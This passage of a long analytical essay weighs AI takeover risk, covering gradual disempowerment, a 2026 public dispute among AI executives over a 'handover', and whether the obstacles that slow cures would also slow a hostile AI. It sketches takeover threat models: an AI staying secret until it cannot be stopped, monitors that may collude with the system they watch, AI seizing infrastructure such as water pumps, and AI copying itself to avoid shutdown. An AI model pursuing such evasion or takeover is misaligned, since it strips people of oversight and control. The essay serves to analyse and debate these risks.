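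*Gradual Disempowerment* anticipates some of this. It considers whether people would notice the process and coordinate to stop it, and argues that they might not manage to, because pressure in one area weakens the defences in another. A government could protect jobs by law, but firms that profit from AI would lobby against the law and fund arguments for repeal. Countries that restrict AI may also fall behind those that don't. This argument is weaker for the beginning of the process, when workers have the most power because firms and states still need them. A strike in 2027 would hurt firms and states far more than one after step 5. Whether people use that power depends on whether they see the danger while life is still fairly comfortable, which neither paper can settle.

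### The dispute over a handover

In November 2026 the heads of the AI companies argued in public about whether people should hand decisions to AI. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, had discussed the subject earlier in *The Silent Consensus*, an essay adapted from a Harvard lecture, which he says reflects only his own views. He asks readers to imagine a company that can do research, negotiate contracts and manufacture with almost no human labour. If people only slow it down, its managers and owners have a strong incentive to give up control. If this happens throughout the economy, markets may come to serve machines at least as much as people. The "silent consensus" is the view that human primacy will end in some such way, which Ball thinks many people in AI hold but seldom state openly.

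On 22 November, two days after the proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI." According to TheWrap's *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence*, he found it hard to imagine people keeping control over unrestrained recursive self-improvement or an AI 1,000 times more capable than they are. He thought a better future was possible if the whole industry left its "default path". The Free Press Journal's *'Humanity Should Not Surrender Control To AI'* notes that he didn't say whether Meta was on that path. Will Fithian, a Berkeley statistician quoted by Common Dreams, complained that Wang offered no alternative and didn't suggest that Meta would slow down. Fithian proposed that training of new frontier models stop immediately and that an agreement be negotiated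 with China.

Then Axios reported that some people at Anthropic believe humans will and should hand over authority safely instead of fighting to keep it, according to Yeni Şafak's *Tech leaders push back on Anthropic view of handing power to AI*. Amodei replied on 25 November in a long post, which NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'* reproduces. He called handing governance to AI "a terrible idea". People have always defended autocracy as faster and more decisive than democracy, and he said the case against autocracy "applies word for word against governance by AI."

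Amodei separates governance from the automation of particular tasks, such as driving a car, designing a cancer drug or writing a whole program. He thinks automation will save many lives, but he would consider limits on AI that builds its successors, and would slow or stop some uses of AI to give workers time to adapt. He also points out that people may want to keep doing some things themselves even if AI does them better. He thinks rival companies sell much the same products as Anthropic while repeating slogans about human control.

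The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* reports this alongside two earlier remarks by Amodei. In February, he told The New York Times, speaking of "life-critical, safety-critical cases", that "we really want to turn it over" to AI. In late 2024, he predicted that AI would lead and give orders to people, but that doesn't show he wanted it to happen. The February remark can also fit his distinction if he meant something like driving, since a self-driving car is safety-critical but doesn't govern anyone.

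Amodei's distinction between tasks and governance is easier to doubt than his sincerity. Designing a drug is a task, and deciding whether to approve it is governance. But if an agency lets AI read the application, check the statistics and draft the decision, it has automated only tasks, yet the official who signs may have little left to decide. Gradual disempowerment would happen through steps like these, each of which Amodei could reasonably support.

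In a 30 November post titled "People must remain in control of the future", OpenAI's Sam Altman and its president, Greg Brockman, called for limits on how intelligent AI may become relative to people. The limits would rise as safeguards and human abilities improve. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports their reasoning that people could lose control of even a perfectly aligned system, one whose goals match its makers'. Kulveit and colleagues had similarly argued that making each AI do what its designers intend isn't enough.

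OpenAI proposes measuring intelligence for this purpose with perplexity alongside other tests. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. A model with a perplexity of 8 is, on average, as unsure about the next piece of text as if it were choosing among eight equally likely options. Perplexity is objective, but it misses a lot. For example, GPT-6 Astra did much better on ARC-AGI-3 with one harness than with another, although the model and its perplexity were the same. A cap on intelligence is also aimed at the later steps, which need AI far more capable than people, so it would do nothing about an official who approves whatever today's AI drafts.

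OpenAI's *Introducing AI Futures* includes the principle that people should keep their autonomy in using AI even if this means giving up some security or economic growth. The headline of TechRadar's *'Entirely automating everything is not the future we want'* states OpenAI's position, though the company also plans to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Altman said, in remarks reported in Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*, that to prevent a gradual handover, companies would have to take account of competitive pressure and of both accidental and deliberate transfers of control.

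Nobody in the dispute has an answer to competitive pressure. In *Being Against Handoverism*, thezvi argues that the companies know people don't want a handover but have no stable alternative. He discusses a proposal by Boaz Barak of OpenAI to use well-behaved AI to monitor the rest and keep badly behaved AI too weak to endanger the world. The proposal requires a cap on the rate of progress, and thezvi says Barak doesn't know a good way to set or enforce one. The only plan thezvi knows of that avoids both a handover and something equally bad is not to build superintelligent AI. That may be too pessimistic, since aviation and medicine have kept costly human checks for decades because every competitor has to follow the same rules. But those rules took many years to write, usually after people had died, and they apply only within a country unless governments agree otherwise.

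All the executives say they oppose a handover, and there is no strong reason to doubt most of them. But the owner of Ball's imaginary company could hand over control without wanting to, simply because the company would go bankrupt otherwise.

### Whether people without work would sit idle

Unlike Underhill in Williamson's story, people with an income and no job would still have many choices, and past experience gives some hints about what they would choose.

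In 1930 John Maynard Keynes predicted in "Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren" that living standards in advanced countries would be four to eight times higher in a hundred years. He thought people would then have so few unmet needs that they might work only 15 hours a week, mainly because they would feel uneasy doing nothing. Output per person in Britain and the United States has already grown by an amount within his predicted range, but a full-time job in either country still takes around 40 hours a week, not much less than in his day.

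Economists have several explanations for why working hours haven't fallen further as productivity has risen. People value many things, such as a house in a good area, for being better than what others have, and growth doesn't make those things less scarce. Keynes recognized this kind of need but underestimated it. Growth also benefited some people far more than others. Employers often prefer one person working 40 hours to two working 20, since each has to be trained and managed. And higher productivity raised wages, so people now give up more pay for each hour they take off.

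The last explanation makes Keynes's mistake a poor guide to a world with very capable AI. The generations he wrote about kept working partly because their work had become more valuable. If AI pushed wages down to $2 an hour, people with another source of income would lose almost nothing by staying home. Most would probably stop doing paid work, and even those who liked their jobs might well quit.

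A large American trial tested how extra money affects work when wages stay the same. Eva Vivalt, Elizabeth Rhodes and colleagues (2024) unconditionally gave 1,000 people on low incomes $1,000 a month for three years, while a comparison group of 2,000 got $50 a month. The participants were between 21 and 40 and lived in Texas and Illinois. The $1,000 group worked about 1.3 hours less per week than the comparison group, and the share who had a job or were looking for one was 2 percentage points lower. They spent more of the freed time on leisure than on anything else.

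So $12,000 a year made people work slightly less, and very few stopped working. But everyone knew the money would end after three years, and it wasn't enough to live on comfortably. A young worker who quit might have struggled to find work again. A permanent income that covered all living expenses would surely have a larger effect, but no trial of that size has tested one.

The trial also measured paid work, but parents at home, students and many retired people are active without a job. Kulveit and colleagues worry about another possibility, that AI makes entertainment and companionship so engaging that people lose interest in running their own affairs. This could partly happen with today's systems, which some people already treat as close friends or romantic partners. But if many people did withdraw, the cause would be what AI offered them in their free time, and losing their jobs would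 only have given them more free time.

At present, AI seems to make people who use it at work busier. Aruna Ranganathan and Xingqi Maggie Ye of the University of California, Berkeley, studied an American technology company with about 200 employees for eight months and reported their findings in February 2026. The company offered AI tools but didn't require anyone to use them. Employees worked faster, took on tasks that other people used to do, and worked during breaks and evenings, often without being asked. The study covered only one company, in an industry full of enthusiasts, and relied mostly on observation and interviews. Some of the extra effort may also fade once the tools are no longer new.

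If it doesn't fade, people could lose influence while working harder than ever. Suppose an employee supervises 20 agents that each finish a piece of work every ten minutes. In a ten-hour day she has 1,200 pieces to approve, which leaves 30 seconds for each if she takes no breaks.

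## Whether the obstacles that slow cures also slow a takeover

People often reply to both pictures by arguing that since AI will not soon solve the world's problems, it will not soon take over either. However fast an AI thinks, cures still have to wait for trials in patients, regulatory approval and manufacturing. The argument works only if these would also slow a takeover.

### What both would need

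Some of the obstacles that slow cures would also slow a takeover. An AI trying to run a country would have to deal with the same power lines, harbours and stubborn officials as one trying to rid the country of malaria. It would need robots, which are still expensive, or people willing to work for it. In a 2026 conversation with the political scientist Yascha Mounk, Arvind Narayanan said that many bottlenecks lie between rising AI capability and its effects, "both good and bad".

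His example is software engineering, where firms have adopted AI fastest. He divides the work into three roughly equal layers: deciding what to build, writing it, and delivering it, which includes checking it and taking responsibility if it fails. AI now writes most of the code, but people still do the other two layers, which have if anything grown to fill the time saved. Even if they hadn't grown, eliminating the writing entirely would make the job only 1.5 times as fast. People also keep some control as long as they decide what to build and handle its delivery.

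Slow adoption protects people best against gradual disempowerment, which happens as firms and governments adopt AI. If a hospital takes twenty years to let AI make its decisions, its staff keep their influence for most of that time. The delay postpones both the benefits and the loss of control, so a country that removes human checks to get cures sooner may also lose control sooner.

The need for someone to answer for a new drug or a bank's software can slow its adoption. It wouldn't slow an AI that breaks the rules, because that AI would act without approval, as a burglar does.

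### What an attacker can skip

If a cure must clear five independent hurdles and has a 60% chance of clearing each, it clears all five only 8% of the time. An attacker with five independent ways into a computer system, each with a 60% chance of working, gets in 99% of the time because only one has to work.

The Slammer computer worm showed in January 2003 how fast an attack can spread when it needs no factory and no permission. It infected at least 75,000 computers and reached more than 90% of the vulnerable ones within ten minutes, according to an analysis by David Moore and colleagues. Microsoft had released a repair six months earlier, but many owners hadn't installed it, whereas the worm spread without anyone having to adopt it.

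Nuclear technology has a similar history. The United States built an atomic bomb in about three years, in secret and without asking the public. Nuclear power, after some seventy years of commercial use, supplies only about a tenth of the world's electricity, partly because power stations need investors, licences and neighbours who accept them. But the bomb also took enormous factories and more than 100,000 workers, so physical requirements were an obstacle to both. Makrehchi (2025), in *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, points out that AI lacks much of this protection, because fission requires rare materials and complex infrastructure, whereas a trained model can be distributed at little cost once someone has released its weights.

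Doing damage is much easier than taking control, though. Slammer existed only in a computer's working memory, so restarting the machine removed it, and installing the patch kept it from coming back. To take over, an AI would have to succeed at several steps in a row, as in Carlsmith's chain, and keep what it gained.

A hostile AI would also have to avoid getting caught, whereas a drug company whose trial fails can publish the result and try again. Suppose each attempt by the AI has a 10% chance of success and a 30% chance that people notice and stop it for good, and that otherwise it can try again. Its chance of succeeding before people stop it is 10/(10 + 30), or 25%. If a takeover takes three such successes, each independent and equally hard, the chance falls to about 1.6%. Needing only one weak place therefore gives the attacker a large advantage at each step but a much smaller one over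 the whole plan.

| Obstacle | Cure | Sudden takeover | Gradual takeover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical trials | Often take years | Few for an attack on computers, more for weapons or robots | Only those that ordinary products need |
| Regulation | Prevents sale before approval | An AI can ignore it, though rules on security may still get in its way | Slows each handover, but competition weakens it |
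| Consent | Patients, doctors and whoever pays must agree | A few paid or deceived helpers may be enough | People give it one decision at a time |
| Materials | Factories, clinics, transport | Little for a break-in; power stations, chip factories and robots to do without people | The same machines as ordinary automation |
| Secrecy | Unnecessary, and openness helps | Vital until people can no longer stop the AI | Unnecessary |
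| Opposition | Usually limited | Nearly everyone, once they notice | Scattered, because many people benefit at first |

Regulation and the need for consent slow a cure much more than they would slow a sudden takeover, while the need for secrecy and opposition from people would slow a takeover much more than a cure. Both need materials, but an AI that uses human labour can put off most of that problem until after it has gained control. The slowness of cures is therefore weak evidence against a sudden takeover, and the fact that people would try to stop it is better evidence.

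### Defenders who also have AI

*Why They Disagree* summarises the case that Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI, made on Lex Fridman's podcast. LeCun expects people to have AI assistants at least as smart as any AI that tries to manipulate them. The assistants would block such attempts much as a spam filter blocks junk mail. He also expects breakthroughs to spread through the industry too quickly for anyone to keep a decisive lead, and says that people have always developed countermeasures to new technology.

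This argument is fairly strong for computers. Defenders can have AI search their own programs for security holes before an attacker finds them, and an AI company can watch everything its agents do. If, in the example above, better software cut the chance of success per attempt from 10% to 2% and better monitoring raised the chance of getting caught from 30% to 60%, the attacker's overall chance at that step would drop from 25% to about 3%. But somebody has to install the repairs, and the owners of the computers that Slammer infected had not done so. AI could install them too if the owners gave it enough access, but that would create a new risk if that AI went wrong.

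The defenders' AI may also share the attacker's faults. If two independent monitors each miss 10% of bad behaviour, together they miss 1%, but two copies of the same model might miss nearly the same 10%, or even cooperate with the system they are supposed to watch.

In biology, having AI on both sides helps the defenders less. COVID-19 reached most countries within about three months of the first reports, while the first fully tested vaccines took most of a year to win approval and then had to reach people who were willing to take them. Like any cure, a defence against a new disease needs trials and consent, which an attacker can skip, so the obstacles that slow cures make a catastrophe more likely here. An attacker would still need laboratory skills and materials, so the early part of such a plan also faces physical obstacles.

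Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks permanent control of superintelligence is impossible, made the opposing case on the same podcast. He said people can recover from mistakes in cybersecurity but would get no second chance after an existential catastrophe. He compared guaranteeing safety to writing the most complex software ever without a single bug and keeping it bug-free for a century. That would be impossible, but defenders can greatly reduce the risk without a guarantee, particularly if early failures are small enough to learn from.

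### Fukuyama and the water pipes

Fukuyama, in *Superintelligence Isn’t Enough* (October 2025), argued that a shortage of intelligence isn't what holds back economic growth. If China, America and Europe grew by 10% a year, he wrote, they would soon run out of farmland, water and energy. This is probably his weakest argument, since better software or medicine can add to output without using much land. He also thinks that inventors will always have to build things, watch them fail and try again, because no machine can simulate the material world well enough to replace this process.

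Fukuyama's best example concerns politics. An engineer at a leading AI company had suggested that artificial general intelligence could soon provide clean water to struggling cities in poor countries. Fukuyama replied that people already know what a good water system looks like, but residents don't want to pay for one, unionised workers fear for their jobs, businesses don't want the streets dug up, and the finance minister has other priorities. In many poor countries, armed gangs also buy water where it is cheap and resell it at extortionate prices. He concluded that a superintelligent machine might understand these obstacles but would have no way to overcome them.

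In 2026 he began to take some catastrophic scenarios more seriously, though he still rejects the idea of explosive growth because materials and politics limit it. These positions may seem inconsistent, since an AI that can't get a water main laid seems unlikely to be able to overthrow a government.

His own example shows how both views could be right. The water gangs don't have to persuade the residents, satisfy the union or win over the finance minister. They can profit from the lack of a good system because they control something people need and are ready to use violence. An AI with access to the pumps could threaten a city in much the same way without solving any of its problems. Political obstacles do little to protect a city from someone who isn't seeking its agreement. Limits to growth don't help much either, because a takeover doesn't require the economy to grow.

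By contrast, if designers can't get a new machine right without trial and error, an AI probably couldn't get a takeover right by planning alone either. It would have to act without having tested its plan in the real world, and a failed attempt might warn everyone. This part of Fukuyama's 2025 argument still gives some reassurance, though less if the AI can practise on small targets unnoticed.

Makrehchi proposes a more general version of this mixed view. He expects society to be able to govern AI's typical effects, as it eventually did with earlier technologies, but thinks the extreme risks could be unlike anything before. His closest precedent is nuclear weapons, which have threatened civilisation since 1945 while ordinary life has gone on under deterrence and treaties.

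### Fast or slow, dangerous or not

Views about the speed of AI's benefits and about the risk of a takeover can therefore come apart, and each combination has defenders.

| | Higher takeover risk | Lower takeover risk |
|---|---|---|
| Fast benefits | Amodei; Yudkowsky, if anyone could control the AI | Prakash Narayanan |
| Slow benefits | Fukuyama since 2026 | Arvind Narayanan and Kapoor; LeCun |

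Dario Amodei, who hopes AI will bring a century of progress in biology in a decade or less, wrote in *Machines of Loving Grace* that most people underestimate both how good AI could be and how bad the risks could be. At an Axios event in September 2025 he put the chance that things go "really, really badly" at 25%, a figure that covers more than takeover. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, from the research organisation Forethought, also describes medical advances that greatly extend healthy life, and lists takeover among the accompanying challenges, whether by AI or by the people who control superintelligence. Those people would start with money, staff and legal authority, so many of the obstacles in the table would hardly slow them.

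Eliezer Yudkowsky thinks a superintelligence would quickly overcome material obstacles, whatever its goal. In his 2023 essay for Time, he argued that such an AI wouldn't stay confined to computers for long, since laboratories already make biological molecules to order. But he expects an uncontrolled superintelligence to kill everyone before anyone benefits.

The investor and podcast host Prakash Narayanan expects very rapid progress but no doom. He told Shapira that much of the talk of doom is about perpetual motion machines, and that he doesn't believe recursive self-improvement is that powerful. Yampolskiy uses the same comparison for the opposite purpose, likening the idea of controlling superintelligence forever to a perpetual motion machine.

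LeCun, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor all doubt that AI will suddenly take over, but for different reasons. LeCun said of human-level AI on Fridman's podcast in 2024, "It's not going to be an event," because he expects progress to be gradual enough for safety measures to keep up. Narayanan and Kapoor, who see AI as a normal technology, rely more on slow adoption and on people keeping control of what AI may do. A jump in capability would therefore weaken LeCun's argument first, while theirs would be weakened more if firms began to give agents broad powers within months. Narayanan and Kapoor don't dismiss the danger. Narayanan told Mounk that existential threats are a valid thing to worry about and that he is glad people research them.

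Only Fukuyama and Prakash Narayanan clearly separate benefits from danger. Among the others, those who expect fast benefits also see a high risk, and those who expect slow benefits see a low one, which may be why the popular reply seems so natural.

### What the disagreement is about

Two studies have tried to find out why informed people reach such different answers. *Why They Disagree*, which three business-school researchers posted in December 2025 and later revised, uses transcripts of 493 episodes of Fridman's podcast from April 2018 to March 2026. Language models extracted each guest's conclusions about AI's risks and effects and the premises behind them. They sorted the premises into current facts, forecasts, claims about causes, definitions and values. They then paired optimistic with pessimistic arguments and looked for where the two contradicted each other.

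The corpus contains 87 optimistic and 106 pessimistic conclusions about existential risk. Pairing each optimistic conclusion with each pessimistic one, except where both came from the same speaker, gave 9,182 pairs. The models classified 82% of these as real conflicts, and in each conflict they separated the root disagreements from those that would disappear if people settled a more basic one.

| Type of premise | Share of premises in the paired arguments | Share of root disagreements |
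|---|---|---|
| Causes | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| Forecasts | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| Current facts | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| Values | 16.6% | 11.1% |

The two sides talk a lot about current facts, but they mostly disagree about causes and about what will happen. LeCun and Yampolskiy both consider extinction unacceptable but disagree about whether capability will arrive slowly enough for safety measures to keep pace, whether good AI systems could make failures recoverable, and whether we can learn anything from the history of countermeasures about disasters that allow no recovery. In the debate about jobs, almost half of the root disagreements are about forecasts. Values and definitions play a larger part in the debate about AI companions, though that sample is too small to be sure.

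The guests of one podcast aren't a representative sample. About three-quarters of the conclusions also rest on at least one unstated premise that the models inferred. Two human reviewers checked 200 of the extracted arguments and had no reservations about 196. But identifying the root of a disagreement takes more judgment than extracting an argument, and people's stated reasons may not be their real ones.

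The other study, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, brought together 11 people concerned about AI and 11 sceptics, who spent eight weeks in April and May 2023 reading, forecasting and talking to one another. The concerned participants were all experts in the field whom the project's funder, Open Philanthropy, and others in the effective altruism movement had recommended. The sceptics were two experts and nine superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of predicting world events. The median sceptic put in 80 hours, compared with 31 for the median concerned participant.

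The sceptics' median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 rose from 0.10% at the start to 0.12% at the end, while the concerned participants' median fell from 25% to 20%. Some of that small convergence had little to do with the discussions, because three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates attributed the change to policymakers and the public paying more attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4. Misunderstanding doesn't explain the gap very well, since each group could summarise the other's arguments accurately.

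Much of the dispute between the sceptics and the concerned group was about obstacles. Both groups expected AI to become capable. The sceptics gave a 90% chance that by 2100 it would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields, and the concerned group gave 88%. They differed more on how soon AI would far surpass people at everything, how often it would develop dangerous goals, how well society would respond, and whether killing every living person would remain difficult even for advanced AI. Some sceptics also thought that AI would need strong physical abilities to do severe harm.

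The 0.12% is an estimate of catastrophe, not of takeover as defined here. Rosenberg and colleagues counted a catastrophe only if humanity died out, or if its population stayed below a million or its economy below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years. A future in which people lived comfortably under AI rule wouldn't count. The median estimate of when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045 among the concerned and 2450 among the sceptics. The two groups gave similar chances, 40% and 30%, of severe harm from AI over the next thousand years, using a broader definition that included very low well-being and the loss of half the population.

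They also looked for questions that would be settled before 2030 and whose answers would bring their views closer. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself and avoid shutdown. Learning the answer would narrow the typical gap from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5 on average. The sceptics generally found theoretical arguments unconvincing but said that real demonstrations of dangerous abilities would sway them. The break-in at Hugging Face was a related demonstration, so the sceptics of 2023 might give higher estimates today. Both groups also said they would learn a lot from whether their peers changed their minds, as Paul Christiano and several forecasters have done in 2026.

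Definitions also cause some of the confusion. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report drafted by language models and checked by researchers, cites a large survey of AI experts. The survey's median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour, so someone who confuses capability with deployment can be wrong by 69 years. But the report also finds that people with similar training in the same organisation, looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions about timelines and risk.

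A single percentage may hide part of the difference. *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, asks readers to imagine a die that has a star on one side and might have stars on three others. The chance of rolling a star is at least 1/6 and could be as high as 4/6. Two people can agree on everything known about the die and still give very different numbers, depending on how they treat the unknown sides. In CSET's view, most of the uncertainty about AI also comes from ignorance rather than chance.

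People who think a catastrophe is unlikely may still take the risk seriously. One sceptic in the 2023 project wrote that governments should respond to a 1% chance of 60% of humanity dying exactly as they would to a 25% chance.
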